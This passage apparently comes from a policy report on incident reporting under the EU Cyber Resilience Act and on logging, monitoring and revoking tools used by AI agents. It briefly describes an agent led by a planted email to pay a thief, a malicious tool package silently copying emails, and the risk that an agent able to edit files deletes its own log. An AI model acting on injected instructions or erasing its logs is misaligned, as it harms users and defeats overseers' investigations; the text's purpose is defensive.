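The CRA's reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, including to products sold before that date. Manufacturers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents. *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, defines an actively exploited vulnerability as one for which there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission. A severe incident harms or could harm a product's ability to protect sensitive or important data or functions, or leads or could lead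 to malicious code running in the product or on its user's systems.

| Report | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of learning of it | Within 24 hours of learning of it |
| Notification | Within 72 hours of learning of it | Within 72 hours of learning of it |
| Final report | Within 14 days of a fix or other protective measure becoming available | Within a month of the notification |

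These deadlines are for notifying the authorities, not for making repairs. The final report on a vulnerability is due only once there is a fix, so a manufacturer that never produces a fix never has to submit that report. The authorities can ask for an interim report in the meantime.

Manufacturers also have some leeway over when the reporting period starts. In the European Commission's reading, as Medam describes it, a manufacturer counts as aware once an initial assessment gives it reasonable certainty that attackers are using the flaw. Evidence sent by an outsider does not start the period by itself. Manufacturers also do not have to report exploitation they already knew about before 11 September.

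The CRA allows fines of up to €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking these duties. But its article on fines, like most of the act, applies only from 11 December 2027.

### Who hears about it

A manufacturer files one notification through a web portal that ENISA opened on the day the duties began. According to the European Commission's page on the reporting rules, *Cyber Resilience Act*, the notification goes to the CSIRT of the country where the company has its main establishment, and that team passes it on.

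| Who | What they receive |
|---|---|
| The company's national CSIRT | Every report |
| ENISA | The same reports at the same time, or only an outline in exceptional cases |
| CSIRTs in other EU countries where the product is available | The report without delay, unless the first CSIRT has security reasons to hold it back |
| Market surveillance authorities | The details they need to enforce the act |
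| Affected users | A warning and, where necessary, steps to protect themselves, with no fixed deadline |
| Makers of other products that connect to it | Nothing, unless they are also users or the flaw is in their component |
| The public | Nothing, unless a CSIRT decides otherwise or the flaw enters the EU database after a fix |

If a manufacturer is slow to warn its users, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act lets the computer security incident response team (CSIRT) warn them instead. Reporting an event does not by itself increase the manufacturer's liability, so it has one less reason to withhold a report.

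Markovic (2026) notes in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* that the portal has no interface for automated reports, so someone must fill in a form for each event. A company that picks the wrong country's CSIRT may have to submit the form again. The portal will accept voluntary reports from researchers and other outsiders in a later phase.

Carmakers can face several reporting deadlines at once. NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity law for important organizations, sets separate deadlines of 24 hours, 72 hours and one month for medium-sized and large vehicle manufacturers to report incidents. Medam points out that one failure on a carmaker's server could require warnings under both NIS2 and the CRA within a day, while the R155 report might not be due until the end of the year.

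Medam also proposes a "shadow clock" for products that the CRA does not cover. A company that found evidence of an attack on such a product would voluntarily follow the CRA's 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines. If the product's maker had not acknowledged the problem within 72 hours, the company would report it to a CSIRT. The developer of a host application could do the same for remote tool servers, most of which probably fall outside the CRA.

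Nobody can yet tell whether the deadlines speed up repairs. Medam found no public case that had triggered a deadline, though most reports stay confidential. ENISA's first report on trends is due by September 2028.

### What an agent's log should hold

Investigators of an attack on an agent need a record that connects the user's request to everything the agent did in response. If the office manager's agent paid a thief, for example, they could answer most of their questions from five log entries that share a request number.

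| Entry | What the host records | What an investigator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The manager's words and the time | What the manager asked for |
| Reading the mail | The email's identifier and a hash of its text | Which text reached the model |
| Proposed payment | The payee, account number and amount, and the source of each | Whether an outsider supplied the account number |
| Approval | Who approved it and what the screen displayed | Whether the manager could have noticed |
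| Payment | The tool-set identifier, the token's serial number and the bank's reference | Which tool acted, and which bank record to compare |

The log should hold the token's serial number and never the token itself. Otherwise, a thief who copied the log could use the token. The host should also store the log where the agent cannot change it. R155 lists unauthorized deletion of event logs among the threats to vehicles, and an agent that can edit files could delete its own log.

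Such a log cannot show why the model chose an action or what happened outside the host. The log of a host using postmark-mcp would have shown an ordinary email going to the right person, because the package added the hidden copy afterward. Finding the extra recipient would have required comparing the log with the email service's own records.

The AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically, and their providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Nannini and colleagues identify a draft European standard, prEN 18229-1, that covers logging, transparency and human oversight. The owner of an agent outside these rules should ask for the log in the contract.

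### Finding misuse and cutting it off

Some problems may be visible only when many users' logs are examined together. For example, if agents at 40 unrelated companies all start paying the same new account, something is probably wrong. A host's developer could look for such patterns, as a vehicle security operations center (VSOC) does across a fleet of cars.

Monitoring is difficult because attacks are rare. Suppose agents make a million tool calls a day, ten of which are attacks, and a detector catches nine of them but also flags 0.1 percent of the harmless calls. It would raise about 1,009 alarms a day, of which fewer than one in a hundred would be real, and analysts would soon stop reading them. The detector would do better if it examined only payments, deletions and messages to new recipients, where alarms are worth checking even if most are false.

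Once the developer has confirmed an attack through a tool, every copy of the host program must stop calling the tool, and the services it connects to must revoke its tokens. Blocking Drift in a host would not have stopped thieves who already had its tokens, because they could query Salesforce directly. Revoking the tokens alone would leave agents sending new data to a hostile server.

The developer can publish a signed list of blocked tools, which each copy of the host downloads every hour and checks before using any tool after a long break. Revoking a token is harder if a user has pasted it into several programs, since this breaks all of them. Using a separate token for each tool avoids this problem and shows which tool leaked.

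If a host can block tools, someone could use a false report to shut down a competitor's product at thousands of companies, and an honest mistake could do the same. To limit the harm, the host could immediately suspend a suspected tool's payments and outgoing messages, leave its harmless functions running, and have a second person review the evidence within a day.

### Incident duties for agents

Whether anyone must report an attack on an agent depends on the product and on what the attacker took.

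- **An installed host or tool server** can come under the CRA's deadlines if a company supplies it commercially in the EU. A malicious tool that the user added might count as a severe incident for the host, because it runs hostile code on the user's system, but this is an untested reading.
- **A leak of personal data** comes under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The organization responsible for the data generally has 72 hours to tell a data protection authority, whether or not an AI agent was involved.
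- **A high-risk AI system** will come under Article 73 of the AI Act once the postponed rules apply. Its provider will have up to 15 days to report most serious incidents and less time for the worst.
- **The most powerful models** already come under a separate duty in the AI Act. Their developers must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay.

American state laws on AI incidents also focus on the models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline. Both laws concern extreme harms, far more serious than an ordinary theft through a payment tool. After such a theft, the company might still have to notify customers under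 older state data breach laws.

The newest international commitment, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), appeared on 9 November and is voluntary. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) has the same opening text, which describes the risks as too large for any one state or company to manage alone. French President Emmanuel Macron said participants in the Paris talks backed faster sharing of alerts about serious incidents, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*.

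Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed the call, and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the text is too weak. The call sets no deadline for an alert, and Google and Meta did not sign. It could still be useful for tools, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all make widely used host applications, and a shared alert that named a malicious server would let all three block it on the same day. However, the call does not require signatories to share that much detail.

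### The privacy cost of monitoring

R155 requires a manufacturer's analysis of vehicle data to respect the privacy rights of owners and drivers, "particularly with respect to consent". It does not specify what happens if a driver refuses. The manufacturer would still have to monitor the vehicle type, but might know nothing about that driver's car.

Other vehicle rules do little to protect personal data. Hegyi and Erdődi compared 16 standards and regulations that affect connected cars and found that only the GDPR and, to some extent, two information-security schemes explicitly cover it. Most of the automotive security standards are mainly about keeping the car working safely. A carmaker could follow them closely and still collect far more data than it needs, as suggested by Subaru's year of stored location history and Cariad's exposure of data from 800,000 cars.

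An agent's log can be more revealing than a car's. It may contain medical letters, salaries and draft complaints about a manager, and in an office the employer may be able to read all of it. An attacker who stole the log would also learn which tools to target next.

Hosts can limit how much private data monitoring exposes. They can check for misuse on the user's own computer and send only alerts elsewhere. They can also record a hash of an email instead of its text, but an investigator would then need the original email to find the hidden instructions, and the attacker may have deleted it. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the full text for 30 days, encrypted with a key that the user's organization holds, and after that to keep only the hashes and the details of consequential actions. Thirty days would be too short for a theft that goes unnoticed until the annual accounts, so a company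 that makes large payments might choose a longer period.

### Cars and tools that outlive their support

Cars often last longer than the networks they connect to. When AT&T shut down its 3G network in February 2022, many older American cars lost remote unlocking and automatic calls for help after a crash. Some carmakers offered new equipment or a software update, while others ended the service. Europe faces the same problem, because the emergency call system that the EU has required in new car models since 2018 was designed for 2G and 3G networks, which carriers are closing.

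When a car loses its network connection, it is protected from remote attacks through that connection. But the manufacturer can no longer repair the car remotely or receive its logs, which leaves it without the means to carry out its continuing duty to monitor the car.

A manufacturer can also go out of business. The electric carmaker Fisker went bankrupt in June 2024, and a leasing company agreed to buy about 3,000 of its remaining cars. The buyer then learned that it might not be able to move the cars from Fisker's servers to its own. R155 requires a manufacturer to tell the authority when it stops making a vehicle type, but has no rule for who takes over monitoring if the manufacturer no longer exists.

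The CRA is more explicit, though most of it does not apply until December 2027. Manufacturers will have to state the month and year support ends when they sell a product and, if the product can display messages, notify users when support ends. A manufacturer that is closing and can no longer meet its duties will have to tell the authorities and, as far as possible, its users beforehand. Importers and distributors who learn that a manufacturer has closed will also have to pass on that information.

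If the operator of a remote tool abandons it and switches off the server, the agents' calls fail and little harm follows. If the operator also lets the web address lapse, a stranger can register the address and receive whatever the agents send. An abandoned package on the user's computer keeps working, but nobody fixes its flaws.

A change of owner can be worse, because the tool still appears to be maintained. In 2018 the volunteer who maintained event-stream, a JavaScript package with close to two million downloads a week, handed it to a stranger who had offered to help. Users who had trusted the first maintainer had not agreed to the change, and the new maintainer added code meant to steal bitcoin.

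Registries could adapt the CRA's closing rules. A publisher would announce the end of support or a transfer, and the registry would pass this to every host. Hosts could then block new connections to an abandoned tool immediately and disconnect existing users after 90 days, giving them time to find a replacement. Hosts should treat a transferred tool as a new one, with new consent and new tokens. Some publishers will disappear without notice, so the registry would also have to act when a publisher doesn't answer its messages or a web address is about to expire.

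### Who should pay for upkeep

Many tool authors are volunteers, and it is unreasonable to expect them to monitor attacks for 28 years. In 2024 an engineer discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression program included in most Linux systems. Someone using the name Jia Tan had added the backdoor after spending more than two years winning the trust of the program's overworked volunteer maintainer. Stricter duties would only have given that maintainer more work.

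The CRA puts lighter duties on open-source "stewards", organizations that support open-source projects without selling them. Stewards must have a security policy and cooperate with authorities. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) adds that, from December 2027, they must report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents to the extent that they are involved in developing the product. These rules provide no funding, but the act allows EU authorities to collect manufacturers' SBOMs and study which open-source components Europe depends on, which would at least show where money is needed.

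The companies that profit from a tool have the strongest reason to pay for it, and the host's developer is the easiest of them to identify. If a host had five million paying users, its developer could set aside ten cents per user each month and raise $6 million a year, enough for 300 grants of $20,000. The developer could give priority to widely used tools that can move money or delete data. Large business customers could also contribute, since a company that runs its payments through a free connector saves the cost of building one.

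A host's developer that pays tool authors might favor tools that suit its own products, so it would be better for an independent foundation to distribute the money. Payment can also make an author a manufacturer under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), so a grant would have to be a donation, with no contract to supply the software.

Funding will not keep every tool maintained, because some authors want to stop. For a widely used tool, the foundation could pay a new maintainer to take over, after which it would check that person's identity and review their first few releases. When the author of any other tool stops maintaining it, the host should tell users that support has ended and disconnect the tool.
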